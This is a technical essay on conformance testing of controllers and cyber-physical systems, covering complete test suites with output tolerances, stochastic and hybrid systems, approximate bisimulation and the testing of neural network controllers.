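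Suppose a system does not conform but passes every test in which an identifier directly follows a state cover sequence. Let ℓ be the smallest length of x for which some v.x or v.x.w reveals a failure. The state cover reaches n states of the system, and the intermediate points within x reach another ℓ − 1. If the system has at most n + k states, then ℓ is at most k + 1, so the suite contains the test that reveals the failure.

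The four-state thermostat meets this bound exactly. Its shortest failure is s followed by s.s.r, so ℓ = 3 and the bound is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

The W and Wp methods are also complete under the same conditions. Hierons and Mousavi think the H-method may be adaptable too, by letting the strongly separating sequence for a pair of states vary from test to test, but they have not proved it. A tester who needs a tolerance therefore cannot yet rely on the shorter suites that H gives for exact outputs.

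### What the tolerance adds to the cost

The upper bound on the number of tests is the same as in the classical method, because each identifier still needs at most n − 1 sequences, but the sequences may have to be longer. Hierons and Mousavi prove that if two states are strongly separable, some sequence of at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs strongly separates them. Running a shortest such sequence from both states produces a series of pairs of states. No pair can occur twice, because the sequence could then be shortened, and n states form only n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

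With exact outputs, n − 1 inputs are always enough to tell two states apart. States that respond identically to all sequences up to a given length form groups, and allowing one more input must split at least one group until every state is alone, which can happen at most n − 1 times. This argument fails for similarity, which is not transitive and so does not divide the states into groups. For ten states, the bound is 9 inputs with exact outputs and 45 with a tolerance. With k = 2, the longest possible test grows from 9 + 3 + 9 = 21 inputs to 9 + 3 + 45 = 57. These are worst cases, and a single input may be enough to tell states apart, as it is for the thermostat.

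The backward search from the classical method also finds these sequences if it starts from the pairs of states that a single input strongly separates. It needs at most n(n − 1)/2 rounds. For a fixed k, the time to generate the whole suite is polynomial in the size of the specification. As before, this time grows exponentially with k, so the extra states still add far more to it than the tolerance does.

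The same search shows whether the method applies. If a round adds no new pairs and some pairs are still missing, the states in those pairs are not strongly separable. Strong separability is a much easier assumption to justify than the limit on the system's number of states, because it concerns only the specification and an engineer can check it by computation before running any tests.

### When ordinary test generators are enough

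Some specifications need no new test-generation algorithm. Hierons and Mousavi say that a specification has *strongly different outputs* if, for each input, any two states give outputs that are either equal or too far apart for any single output to be similar to both. For real-valued outputs with tolerance t, this means that the two outputs are either equal or differ by more than 2t. Separation and strong separation then coincide, so engineers can generate tests with existing tools for the W, Wp or HSI method. They need to allow for the tolerance only when they compare each observed output with the specified one.

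Controllers that choose from a short list of commands, such as accelerate, coast and brake, meet this condition if the distance between different commands is infinite. The thermostat does not meet it at a tolerance of 0.5, but would at 0.49.

### Specifications whose modes barely differ

Hierons and Mousavi leave to future work any specification that is non-deterministic or incomplete, or in which some states are not strongly separable.

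Their paper does not discuss learned controllers, but the requirement of strong separability could be a serious obstacle for them. A network trained to imitate a specified controller usually reproduces its outputs only approximately, so the tolerance has to be fairly large, and the gaps between modes have to be more than twice the tolerance.

A cruise controller might have a normal mode and an economy mode whose throttle commands never differ by more than three percentage points on the inputs the specification covers. If the trained network is accurate to within two points, the tolerance is 2, and the gap between the modes' commands would have to exceed 4. A network that commands the value halfway between the two modes is at most 1.5 points from each, so the tests cannot establish which mode it is in. The theorem then gives no guarantee, even if the network conforms perfectly.

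The output range also limits how many states a single input can tell apart. Suppose a controller has one output between −1 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.25. Two states' outputs must then differ by more than 0.5 to be distinguishable, and at most four values in the range can all be that far apart. A specification with ten states would need more than one input to tell them all apart, whatever its outputs.

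If a controller has many outputs, the choice of metric strongly affects which modes count as separated. Suppose a robot has 20 joints and each joint's command has its own tolerance. One suitable metric divides the error in each command by that command's tolerance and takes the largest result, with t = 1. Two modes are then strongly separated if any joint's command differs by more than twice its tolerance. Averaging the 20 results instead would make strong separation much harder to achieve. If one command differed by ten times its tolerance and the others not at all, the average would be only 0.5, which is too small even for ordinary separation.

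When an input fails to separate two modes strongly, the easiest remedy is to try another, such as *switch* instead of *read*. A longer sequence may also work if it first brings the controller into a situation where its modes clearly differ. For instance, the economy mode might hold back much more on a steep hill. The backward search finds such a sequence whenever the specification contains one, but for this example the engineer must have included hills among the inputs.

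If no such sequence exists, an engineer could add an output that names the current mode. The thermostat's "on" and "off" already work much like this. A neural network has no built-in label for its mode, so the engineer would have to train it to produce one and include the label among the outputs in the specification. The proof would then rely only on the fact that a deterministic system that gives two different labels for the same input must have been in two different states. The label would not have to correspond to anything an engineer would recognise as a mode inside the network.

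Hierons and Mousavi also suggest reducing the tolerance by using better measuring equipment or by repeating test runs to get more precise estimates (which the next section discusses). For the thermostat they propose 0.1 degrees, although anything below 0.5 would do. How far the tolerance can be reduced depends on what it is for. Suppose the engineers accept a deviation of up to d in the controller itself, and the instruments add a fixed error of up to e. To avoid failing acceptable controllers, the tester has to set the tolerance t to d + e. The gap between two modes then has to exceed 2d + 2e, and better instruments reduce only the 2e.

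Reducing d changes the requirement. The thermostat that reads 19.5 and 20.5 conforms at a tolerance of 0.5 but is faulty at 0.1. In a learned controller, d mostly has to allow for the error left over from training. If the modes are less than 2d apart, no instrument is good enough to tell them apart, and the engineers need either a more accurate network or a specification with modes that are further apart.

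## Controllers and plants that behave randomly

The tolerance result assumes a deterministic system. A learned controller that samples its actions breaks this assumption, and physical plants break it even more often. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) points out that sensors have measurement noise, actuators vary in manufacture, and most physical phenomena are inherently random.

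Whether randomness affects the next state matters a great deal for a complete test suite. Repeating a test takes the system through the same states each time if only the outputs are random, but can lead to different states if the transitions are random too. A policy that draws its actions at random but updates its memory from its inputs alone has random outputs but not random transitions. Once that policy drives a car, the closed loop has random transitions, because the car's next position depends on the action drawn.

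### The price of estimating random outputs

Hierons and Mousavi's theorem does not require outputs to be numbers, and they mention that an output could be a probability distribution. For example, a specification might require a controller in a certain state to brake with probability 0.9. The machine is still deterministic for the purposes of the proof, because the same state and input always give the same distribution. Hierons, Merayo and Núñez had earlier adapted state counting to a similar case, in which the system's actions are deterministic but their timing is random.

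A tester has to estimate a distribution by running the same test many times. Hierons and Mousavi suggest using statistical hypothesis tests for this but do not work out how many runs these tests would need. The following calculation is not in their paper. It combines their theorem with a standard statistical bound and applies to yes-or-no outputs, such as braking or not braking.

Suppose every estimated probability is within e of the true one. If a system's true probabilities are within t of the specified ones, its estimates can differ from the specified ones by up to t + e, so the tester has to accept differences of that size. An estimate that is off by t + e can also come from a true deviation of t + 2e, so passing shows conformance only at a tolerance of t + 2e. Strong separation requires the specified probabilities for two states to differ by more than twice this tolerance, or 2t + 4e.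 With t = 0.1 and e = 0.05, a pass shows conformance to within 0.2, and the states must be more than 0.4 apart. A single yes/no output can then distinguish at most three states, because probabilities only range from 0 to 1.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs. In N independent runs, the observed frequency differs from the true probability by more than e with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2Ne²). If the suite checks M outputs, the chance that at least one estimate is that far off is at most M times as large (the union bound). To keep this chance below δ, which here is a small probability and not the transition function, each test needs

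N = ln(2M/δ) / (2e²)

runs. The thermostat suite for k = 0 has three tests with eight outputs in total, so M = 8. The last row of the table is for a suite of 100,000 tests with six outputs each.

| Outputs checked (M) | Precision (e) | Chance of error (δ) | Runs per test | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.05 | 1% | 1,476 | 4,428 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.0001% | 3,318 | 9,954 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 1% | 5,903 | 17,709 |
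| 8 | 0.01 | 1% | 36,889 | 110,667 |
| 600,000 | 0.05 | 1% | 3,721 | 3.7 × 10⁸ |

Doubling the precision by halving e quadruples the number of runs, while making an error ten thousand times less likely little more than doubles it. At one test per second, running 100,000 tests once takes 28 hours, but running each of them 3,721 times takes almost 12 years.

Real-valued outputs, such as a randomly drawn torque, need not require more samples. The tester can compare cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability that the output is at or below each value, and use the largest gap between them as the distance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then gives the same formula for N. Qin and colleagues use an error term of this form in their estimates.

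Repeated runs also help when the system is deterministic and only the measurements are random. Suppose a thermometer adds an independent random error of up to half a degree in either direction, averaging zero. If a test takes up to eight readings and is run 1,476 times, then by Hoeffding's inequality there is at least a 99% probability that every averaged reading is within 0.05 degrees of the true value. Extra runs can therefore reduce the tolerance, as Hierons and Mousavi propose. Averaging does not remove a constant error, such as that of a thermometer that always reads 0.3 degrees too high.

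Testers can often read a neural policy's action probabilities inside the network, and then they need one run instead of thousands. If engineers deploy the policy without random draws, they can also test it without them.

A tester who relies on repeated runs has to make sure they are independent. Resetting the controller may also reset its pseudo-random generator, and then all 1,476 runs will be identical.

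### Rare failures within the tolerance

With t = 0.1, a controller that should never accelerate towards an obstacle still conforms if it does so one time in ten. Safety usually depends on much smaller probabilities. A controller that makes ten decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, fails about once every 28 hours.

To rule out a one-in-a-million failure by estimating its probability, the tester would have to set t to zero and e to half a millionth, and the formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹³ runs per test. Failing the system the first time it does something that the specification completely forbids takes far fewer runs. A failure with probability p does not appear in N runs with probability (1 − p)^N, so for p = 10⁻⁶, about 4.6 million runs give a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. This method does not need the union bound, because the tester only has to catch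 a faulty system at one output.

For the three thermostat tests, this comes to 14 million runs, or 160 days at one run per second. For 100,000 tests, it would take more than 14,000 years, and even then rarer failures could remain.

One could also define the distance between "never" and "almost never" as infinite, as Hierons and Mousavi do for "on" and "off". Any controller that could take a forbidden action, however rarely, would then be non-conforming, but no finite number of runs could show that a controller never takes one. Reading the probabilities from the network may show at once that the controller is non-conforming, because networks that choose among a few actions usually end in a softmax function, which gives every action a probability above zero. To rule an action out, engineers have to block it explicitly or stop choosing actions by sampling.

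### When the next state is random too

Suppose the thermostat's relay sticks, so each *switch* has a 90% chance of moving it to the other state and a 10% chance of doing nothing. Suppose also that *switch* gives no output, so only a *read* distinguishes Off from On. After one *switch*, 90% of runs are in On. After two, 18% are, and after three, 75.6% are. The percentage approaches 50% without ever repeating.

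Treating the outputs as distributions no longer helps, because each additional *switch* produces a new distribution of readings. The two-state thermostat would become a deterministic machine with infinitely many states. The HSI proof depends on the system having at most m states, so it does not apply here.

A tester who overlooks random transitions can also pass a dangerous system. Suppose the specification requires a controller to brake with probability one half at every step, independently of earlier steps. Ten steps without braking should happen in one run out of 1,024. A faulty controller draws only once, at reset, and then brakes either at every step or at none, so half of its runs never brake. It still passes any suite that checks the frequencies one step at a time, because at each step it brakes in half of all runs.

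The problem is easier when the outputs reveal which transition occurred. In an observable machine, the state, input and output together determine the next state, so a tester can sort the runs by their outputs and follow each group separately. In *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models*, Sachtleben and Peleska (2021) assume that machines are observable, since algorithms can convert any non-observable FSM into an observable one with the same possible behaviour. The conversion can add states, and the limit m applies to the converted machine.

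### Assuming that every outcome has appeared

The older literature on nondeterministic machines mostly leaves out probabilities. A nondeterministic specification lists the allowed outputs, and the system must not produce any others. In Sachtleben and Peleska's main example, a card reader may or may not ask for a PIN for a small payment.

To make a finite suite complete, Sachtleben and Peleska adopt the usual "complete testing assumption", which is that the tester knows a number of runs sufficient for the system to show every response it can give to a test. The tester then repeats every test that many times.

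The rest of the method resembles HSI, with stricter conditions on the specification. The state cover includes only states that some input sequence is certain to reach. All ten states of the card reader qualify, but a specification of a drone in gusty wind might have few that do. To tell two states apart, the tester uses inputs for which the states' sets of possible outputs do not overlap, or inputs after which further testing can always distinguish them. Strong separability is closely related, because if we treat a tolerance as allowing every output within t of the specified one, the two sets do not overlap exactly when the specified real-valued outputs are more than 2t apart.

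If a system is truly random, the complete testing assumption can hold only with high probability. If an outcome occurs in 10% of runs, 44 runs give a 99% chance of seeing it. But if a fault appears only when a 10% outcome occurs at each of six steps, it appears in one run in a million, and the tester needs 4.6 million runs for the same chance. The assumption therefore amounts to claiming that no important sequence of outcomes is very rare, which is hard to justify for a plant with many small disturbances.

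*Testing a probabilistic FSM using interval estimation* describes a method that tests the transition probabilities. The method identifies states partly by comparing probabilities, and calculates the number of repetitions from the confidence level and precision that the tester wants. Its verdict on the transition probabilities holds only at that confidence level.

### Testing combinations of states

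Kocsis and colleagues instead assume in their effectful W-method that each input sequence has one definite, observable result, even if the automaton can follow many paths. For a nondeterministic automaton, the result is whether at least one path ends in an accepting state. In a weighted automaton, every transition carries a number, and the result comes from multiplying the numbers along each path and adding up the products.

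The method works with combinations of states rather than single ones. One example is a nondeterministic automaton that accepts a sequence of a's and b's if the third letter from the end is an a. It has four states, but input sequences can lead it to eight sets of possible states. An ordinary state cover would need a sequence for each set. The effectful version needs only four sequences, because the other four sets are unions of the sets these reach. In larger automata of the same family, each extra state doubles the number of sets but adds only one to the number of sequences needed.

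The weighted example has the same four states but outputs numbers instead of yes or no. If the third letter from the end is an *a*, the output is 2 to the power of the number of *a*'s before it, and otherwise it is 0. The automaton can reach infinitely many combinations of its states, but they can all be built from the four it reaches after ε, *a*, *aa* and *aaa* by adding, subtracting and multiplying by whole numbers. For example, the combination after *ab* is twice the one after ε, minus twice the one after *a*, plus the one after *aa*. The same sum predicts outputs when each sequence is followed by the same letters. The outputs for *aaa*, *aaaa* and *aaaaa* are 1, 2 and 4, so the predicted output for *abaaa* is 2 × 1 − 2 × 2 + 4 = 2, which matches the rule above.

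For k = 0, each word in the suite consists of one of these four sequences, then at most one letter, then one of the four again. Removing duplicates leaves 24 words: the eight with zero to seven a's and no b, and the sixteen with a single b and up to three a's on each side.

The guarantee covers only automata in which the chosen state cover, followed by at most k more inputs, reaches enough combinations to build all the reachable ones, not all automata up to a certain size. In the nondeterministic example with k = 0, the deterministic automata it covers have at most four states, and some deterministic automata of that size are not covered. To justify the assumption, the tester therefore has to know something about which combinations the system reaches, not just how many states it has.

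This approach would suit the thermostat with the sticking relay. Its infinitely many distributions are all mixtures of two, the one before any *switch* and the one after the first. For example, the 18% after two switches is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 0%. Kocsis and colleagues say their method applies to probabilistic automata, but they think such models need "additional analysis". Each test requires an exact output distribution, which testers often have to approximate by sampling. The framework does not cover HSI or Wp, because their identifiers depend on the state. Leaving out HSI is the smaller limitation, since Hierons and Mousavi's tolerance result also holds for the W-method.

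### Small errors that grow

Adding a tolerance to a theory of random transitions is hard even if the tester knows every probability exactly. For example, a brake might have two states, Holding and Released, and two inputs, *wait* and *release*. The specified brake stays in Holding until it receives *release*. A faulty brake has the same two states, but each *wait* has a small probability r of releasing it.

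If the longest test in a suite has L inputs, the faulty brake gives a wrong output with a probability of at most L × r at any step. When r is less than t/L, this probability is always within the tolerance, so the brake passes. But after enough waits, it will almost certainly release. With r = 0.001, it has released in 0.5% of runs after five waits and in 63% after a thousand.

Since r can be as small as we like, every finite suite will pass some non-conforming brake of this kind. So when transitions can be random, no finite suite is complete for a tolerance on probabilities, even if the system has only two states. The deterministic theorem holds because cutting a loop out of a failing sequence doesn't make the failure any smaller. Here each pass through the loop adds to the failure, so removing passes makes it smaller.

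A tester can get around the problem by limiting the guarantee to runs of a fixed length, or by assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. The complete testing assumption is a version of the second idea. Either approach requires someone to justify a number in addition to m.

A neural network's outputs can also vary from run to run even when it draws no random numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and parallel processors do not always add in the same order. For a memoryless policy with numerical outputs, testers can usually allow for the difference by setting a tolerance. In a recurrent policy, the difference enters the hidden state, and near the boundary between two modes it could send the policy into the wrong mode, which would be a random transition. Engineers can prevent this by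 fixing the order of the operations, but doing so often makes the network somewhat slower.

### Comparing neural controllers statistically

Engineers can also compare two controllers statistically without a complete suite. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) did this for neural networks that keep a simulated car in its lane. The networks imitated a model-predictive controller, which chooses its steering by repeatedly solving an optimization problem. This is often too slow to do in real time, so a network that behaves the same way would be a useful replacement.

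Wang and colleagues trained networks with 30, 45, 60 and 300 neurons per layer on examples of the original controller's decisions. They simulated a car travelling at 15 metres per second from random starting conditions, with up to a metre of sideways error. For each run they recorded the settling time, which is the time the car took to bring this error below a set threshold. A network conformed if, at every moment, the proportion of runs that had settled differed from the original controller's by less than a limit c.

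Their test is based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Their test keeps drawing samples until there are enough to decide, with a chosen confidence, whether the true gap is above or below c. The table shows the results at 99% confidence.

| Allowed gap (c) | 30 neurons per layer | 45 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | fail, 43 samples | pass, about 10,000 samples |
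| 0.25 | fail, 25 samples | fail, about 950 samples |
| 0.10 | fail, 18 samples | fail, about 210 samples |
| 0.05 | fail, 16 samples | fail, about 130 samples |

For the smallest network, the measured gap was close to 1, so its settling times hardly overlapped with the original controller's. For the 45-neuron network, the gap was about 0.36, close to the limit of 0.40, which is why the test needed so many samples to reach a verdict.

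Wang and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently large network can replace the original controller in terms of settling time. This seems generous to me, because a gap of 0.36 means that at some moment the proportions of settled runs under the two controllers differed by 36 percentage points, and the network failed at every stricter limit. The pass is also less certain than 99%, because the test recalculates its confidence after each batch of samples and stops as soon as the figure is high enough, while the formula is meant for a number of samples fixed in advance.

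Larger networks did not help much. With 200 samples per controller, the gap was 0.31 for 45 and 60 neurons and 0.35 for 300. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to overfitting, but with so few samples, chance alone can move the gap by more than 0.1.

The same test compared how long a simplified model of a Toyota powertrain and the detailed model took to reach their working range, and it rejected the simplified model at every limit from 0.05 to 0.40. This is a warning for conformance testing in general, because engineers tend to derive specifications from simplified models.

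Two systems with matching distributions can also differ greatly on individual runs. One controller might recover quickly from errors to the left and slowly from errors to the right, and another might do the opposite. If both kinds of error are equally common, the two controllers' settling times have the same distribution. Qin and colleagues criticise Wang and colleagues' definition for this reason. They propose running both systems on the same input and measuring the distance between the two trajectories. The systems conform if this distance stays below a limit with, say, 95% probability.

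In the basic method, the tester collects pairs of runs and sorts the pairs by the distance between their two runs. With 50 pairs and a 5% failure probability, the second-largest distance is the bound. For a simple simulated vehicle, 50 pairs gave a bound of 0.78 and 3,000 pairs gave 0.71. These bounds held for 98.7% and 95.2% of 1,000 new pairs, respectively.

With this kind of conformance, other requirements carry over from the first system to the second. If the first system meets a requirement with enough margin in 99% of runs, and the distance bound holds in 95%, then the second system meets it in at least 94%, with a smaller margin. This guarantee doesn't require a maximum number of states. But it doesn't limit how badly the remaining runs can go, and it covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

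Qin and colleagues also propose a version for all inputs in a given range, which tests a grid of inputs and assumes that the distance changes only gradually between them. Their proof goes from a 95% guarantee at each grid point to a 95% guarantee for all of them at once. That step needs a union bound, so the method requires more testing than their theorem implies.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds how far a mathematical model can be from a realistic, random simulator for each state and input, with a probabilistic guarantee. It then uses this bound to design a controller that still meets its specification in the simulator, so the design accounts for the gap instead of treating it as a test failure. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes testing whole systems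 with learned components against explicit requirements such as traffic rules and physical constraints. A later section covers methods for proving probabilistic properties of a recurrent policy from its weights.

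## Continuous time and continuous physical state

To test a physical system as an FSM, a tester has to divide time into steps and physical quantities such as speed into a finite number of states. Either division can undermine the guarantee of a complete test suite.

### Hybrid systems and late switches

A hybrid system has discrete modes, and within each mode its physical quantities change continuously. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) describes such systems as hybrid automata. Each mode has its own differential equations, and conditions called guards determine when the system switches to another mode. A switch can also change a quantity abruptly, as when a ball bounces. The thermostat is a simple hybrid system because its temperature falls steadily in Off and rises steadily in On.

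Real systems rarely switch at exactly the specified moment, because clocks drift and cheap components respond late. Suppose a pump should raise the pressure from 0 to 10 bar at 2.00 seconds but does so at 2.05. A pointwise comparison of the specified and actual pressures at each moment gives a maximum error of 10 bar, the same as if the pump had never started. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu point out in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (2015) that pointwise comparisons give large distances between models that engineers consider close.

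(τ, ε)-conformance allows errors in both time and value. For every moment in one run, the other run must have a value within ε at some moment less than τ away, and vice versa. Abbas and colleagues also fix a maximum duration and number of mode switches.

The Skorokhod metric is stricter because it preserves the order of events. It stretches and compresses one run's timeline to match the other's, without reversing or skipping any part. The distance is the larger of the greatest time shift and the greatest remaining difference in value, using the stretching that makes this result smallest. Engineers first choose a scale for comparing seconds with bars.

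The table applies these definitions, with limits of 0.1 seconds and 0.5 bar, to three faulty pumps. In each case, the tester sees only the pressure.

| Actual behaviour | Pointwise | (τ, ε) | Skorokhod |
|---|---|---|---|
| on at 2.05 | fail | pass | pass |
| on at 1.95, off at 2.00, on again at 2.05 | fail | pass | fail |
| on at 2.20 | fail | fail | fail |

The second pump passes the (τ, ε) comparison because each of its pressures occurs in the specified run less than 0.1 seconds earlier or later. The Skorokhod metric detects the flicker because stretching the timeline cannot turn one switch into three. If the tester can count mode switches, (τ, ε)-conformance detects it too, since two moments then match only if the same number of switches came before each.

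Both papers test conformance by searching for inputs that make the behavior of two systems diverge. Deshmukh and colleagues found two models that differed only in the numerical method for solving their equations, yet deviated enough to violate a requirement on settling time. Such a search can find faults, but finding none does not prove conformance, and Abbas and colleagues call theirs a "best effort framework".

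### What the complete-suite theorem says about time

Hierons and Mousavi cite (τ, ε)-conformance as a motivation for their work and note that no theory of complete test suites existed for it. Their theorem covers only errors in value, because it compares outputs step by step.

Time enters the theorem only through the inputs. One input might mean "wait 0.1 seconds", with the tester reading the pressure after each wait. Whether the test detects a late switch then depends on when the switch occurs relative to the readings. If the pump should start at 1.98 seconds but starts at 2.03, the reading at 2.0 is wrong by 10 bar. With the same 0.05-second delay, if it should start at 2.02 but starts at 2.07, every reading is correct.

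The tester also misses anything that happens entirely between two readings, and learns nothing about commands that arrive between steps. Shorter steps reduce these problems but require more states. A fault that depends on remembering something for half a second may add five states with steps of 0.1 seconds, and fifty with steps of 0.01 seconds. With only two inputs, the number of sequences to try from each state then rises from 64 (2⁶) to about two quadrillion (2⁵¹).

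For systems that mostly wait for events, an alternative is to treat time as an output. The input "wait for the next switch" could return the number of seconds that passed, with its own tolerance. The theorem then applies unchanged, because its outputs can be any quantities with a distance defined between them. However, this limits the error in each interval, not the total delay. A lamp that should flash every second but takes 1.001 seconds conforms at a tolerance of 0.1 seconds, even though it is a second behind after a thousand flashes.

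Under (τ, ε)-conformance with τ = 0.1, the same lamp stops conforming after about a hundred flashes. The error grows with every flash, as it did with every wait for the faulty brake, so a lamp with a small enough drift stops conforming only after the longest test has ended. No finite suite can therefore catch every slow lamp. A complete suite would again need a further assumption, such as a limit on the length of runs (which Abbas and colleagues include) or a minimum drift for faulty lamps.

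### Testing the controller or the closed loop

A tester can run the controller alone, feeding it sensor readings and checking its commands. The state is then the controller's memory, and reloading the software resets it. A complete suite tries every short sequence of inputs, including some that are physically impossible. For example, a car's controller might receive a speed of 0 and, a tenth of a second later, 30 metres per second. A failure on such a sequence may not matter on the road, but a tester who leaves the sequence out can no longer rely on the completeness theorem.

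In a closed-loop test, the plant produces the sensor readings, and the tester chooses only outside influences such as a target speed or a gust of wind. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verifying neural controllers, writes the closed loop as

x′ = f(x, π(x)) = g(x),

where x is the plant's state, π is the controller, f describes the plant, and x′ is the plant's state one step later. The controller here is memoryless, but the closed loop is not, because x carries over from step to step. The system under test now includes every position, speed and temperature that affects later outputs, so it has a continuum of states.

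A reset has to restore all of these quantities. If a robot starts one test with its arm slightly lower than in the last, or with a warmer motor, the two tests begin in different states. The completeness proof combines observations from many tests and assumes that they all begin in the same state. Physical resets are always approximate, so the tester needs to know how much a small difference in starting state can affect the outputs.

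A simulator can restore its state exactly, but passing the suite in simulation shows only that the simulated closed loop conforms. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation until experiments on a physical testbed revealed the hardware's limits.

### When a finite machine can stay close to a continuous system

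Some continuous systems stay close to a finite one forever. Approximate bisimulation, which Girard and Pappas introduced, makes this idea precise. It pairs states of one system with states of another so that

- the outputs of paired states differ by at most ε;
- whenever either system makes a move, the other has a matching move, and the two new states are again a pair.

Two systems that start in paired states can therefore stay within ε of each other for any number of steps.

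The usual way to build the finite system is to lay a grid over the plant's states and round to the nearest grid point after every step. Rounding errors would normally accumulate, but they stay bounded if the system is incrementally stable, meaning that runs with the same inputs converge wherever they start. Suppose each step shrinks the distance between two such runs to at most c times what it was, with c < 1, and rounding adds at most r. An error e then becomes at most c × e + r, so an error that starts at zero never exceeds r/(1 − c). With c = 0.9 and r = 0.01, the limit is 0.1.

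*Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (Pola, Girard and Tabuada, 2007) proves a more general version. Every incrementally stable system has such an approximation for any ε above zero, and it is finite if the plant's states are confined to a bounded region. The paper also shows that an unstable system may have no such approximation. In the system dx/dt = x, two runs that start a millionth apart are one unit apart after about 14 seconds. No system with a countable number of states can stay within a fixed distance of all that system's runs, because some abstract state would have to represent two different starting points, and the runs from those points eventually move arbitrarily far apart.

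The worked example is a damped pendulum with a 25-state approximation and an error of at most 0.25. The calculation appears to be mistaken, because it uses a rate of 2.08 per second for how quickly differences between runs fade. With the stated length, mass and friction, a small difference in angle near the rest position fades at only about 0.35 per second. An error of 0.25 in the angle then shrinks to about 0.13 in one two-second step, and rounding can add 0.2, giving 0.33, which is above the claimed limit. The theorem still holds, but this example needs a finer grid or longer steps.

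*Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation* (Girard, 2012) approximates a building with two rooms and one heater to within 0.25 degrees, for temperatures between 20 and 22. Its states are the points of a grid, and there are about a million of them, partly because Girard also wants a controller that needs only the rounded temperatures. About 74,000 points, or 272 values per room, would be enough for the approximation alone by the rule r/(1 − c). The grid has to be this fine because the rooms respond slowly. Each control period shrinks differences by only 2%, so c is 0.98.

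The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of physical quantities. At the same spacing, three rooms need 20 million points and six rooms need 4 × 10¹⁴. A robot arm with six joints has twelve quantities, an angle and a speed for each joint, and even ten values for each quantity would give 10¹² states. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) notes that the work required typically also grows exponentially with the dimension of the inputs.

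If a plant is incrementally stable, the tester can also reset it by holding the inputs constant and waiting for the effects of the last test to fade. This can be slow, because the tester has to wait before every test. By Girard's figures, two runs of the building that start 2 degrees apart can take about 143 control periods to come within 0.1 degrees of each other.

### Neural networks in the loop

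Even if the plant is incrementally stable, the closed loop may not be. Suppose a controller turns a heater on below 20 degrees. Two rooms at 19.99 and 20.01 degrees receive opposite commands, and their temperatures start to diverge. A neural network controller can behave similarly if its output changes steeply with its input.

Limiting this steepness is enough to guarantee stability in some cases. Suppose one step multiplies differences in the plant's state by at most c, a difference in commands adds at most b times its size, and a memoryless controller's command changes by at most L times the change in the state. The closed loop then multiplies distances by at most c + bL, so it is incrementally stable if c + bL < 1. This condition is conservative because it ignores that good feedback usually corrects differences. It can never hold for a plant that is unstable without its controller, such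 as a balancing robot, so an engineer would then have to analyse the combined map g directly.

Recent tools can provide some of the necessary bounds. The verifier in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* computes a region guaranteed to contain every state that g can reach in one step from a given set of states. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) replaces complicated dynamics with a neural network and proves a bound on the error throughout a region. An engineer could then turn the network into a finite machine by rounding its states to a grid, and add the two errors. If the approximation is off by at most 0.005 per step, rounding adds at most 0.01 and c is 0.9, the total error stays below 0.015/(1 − 0.9) = 0.15.

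*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) proves that the closed loop is safe without looking for an equivalent finite machine. The learned controllers it uses divide the plant's states into finitely many cells and choose one action for each cell. Starting from a set of possible plant states, the method calculates one or more boxes containing every state the plant could be in after each step. If no box or path between boxes touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps. If a step also adds no new states, the controller is safe forever. When the proof fails, the method changes the actions in selected cells, sometimes several steps before the danger, and tries again. It repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks, including docking and driving a car.

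The finite number of cells does not make this closed loop an FSM. Two plant states in one cell receive the same action but may move to different cells, so the number of cells cannot serve as m. The proof does not need m, but needs a model of the plant. It can also fail for a safe controller, because the boxes include states that the plant never reaches. Kresse and colleagues note that calculating the reachable states exactly is not a general solution, since it is undecidable whether a sufficiently general hybrid system can reach a given state.

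*Closing the Loop* (2026) also verifies neural controllers together with their plants, but only over a fixed number of steps, whereas a complete test suite's guarantee covers runs of any length.

### A system that is only approximately finite

The finite-state assumption does not have to hold exactly. The following extension is not in Hierons and Mousavi's paper, but it needs only their theorem and the triangle inequality. Suppose that

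- some FSM, called A here, has at most m states, and the system's outputs stay within η of A's at every step of every input sequence;
- every two specification states are strongly separable at tolerance t + η, which for real-valued outputs means that some input sequence makes them differ by more than 2t + 2η at some step.

The tester builds the m-complete suite for tolerance t + η but fails the system if any output is more than t from the specified one. If the system passes, it conforms within t + 2η:

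1. In every test, the system's outputs are within t of the specification and within η of A. So A's outputs are within t + η of the specification, and A would pass the suite at that tolerance.
2. A has at most m states, so by the theorem it conforms within t + η on every input sequence.
3. The system is always within η of A, so it is always within t + 2η of the specification.

With t = 0.2 and η = 0.05, the outputs that distinguish two specification states must differ by more than 0.5, and passing shows conformance within 0.3. A system that conforms within 0.2 always passes, while one whose largest error is between 0.2 and 0.3 may pass or fail.

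Only A has to be deterministic and start each test in exactly the same state. The system can have small random disturbances and imperfect resets, and one run per test is still enough, as long as every run stays within η of A. In a closed loop that shrinks differences by a factor c at each step, a reset error of at most ρ and disturbances of at most w per step add no more than ρ + w/(1 − c) to η.

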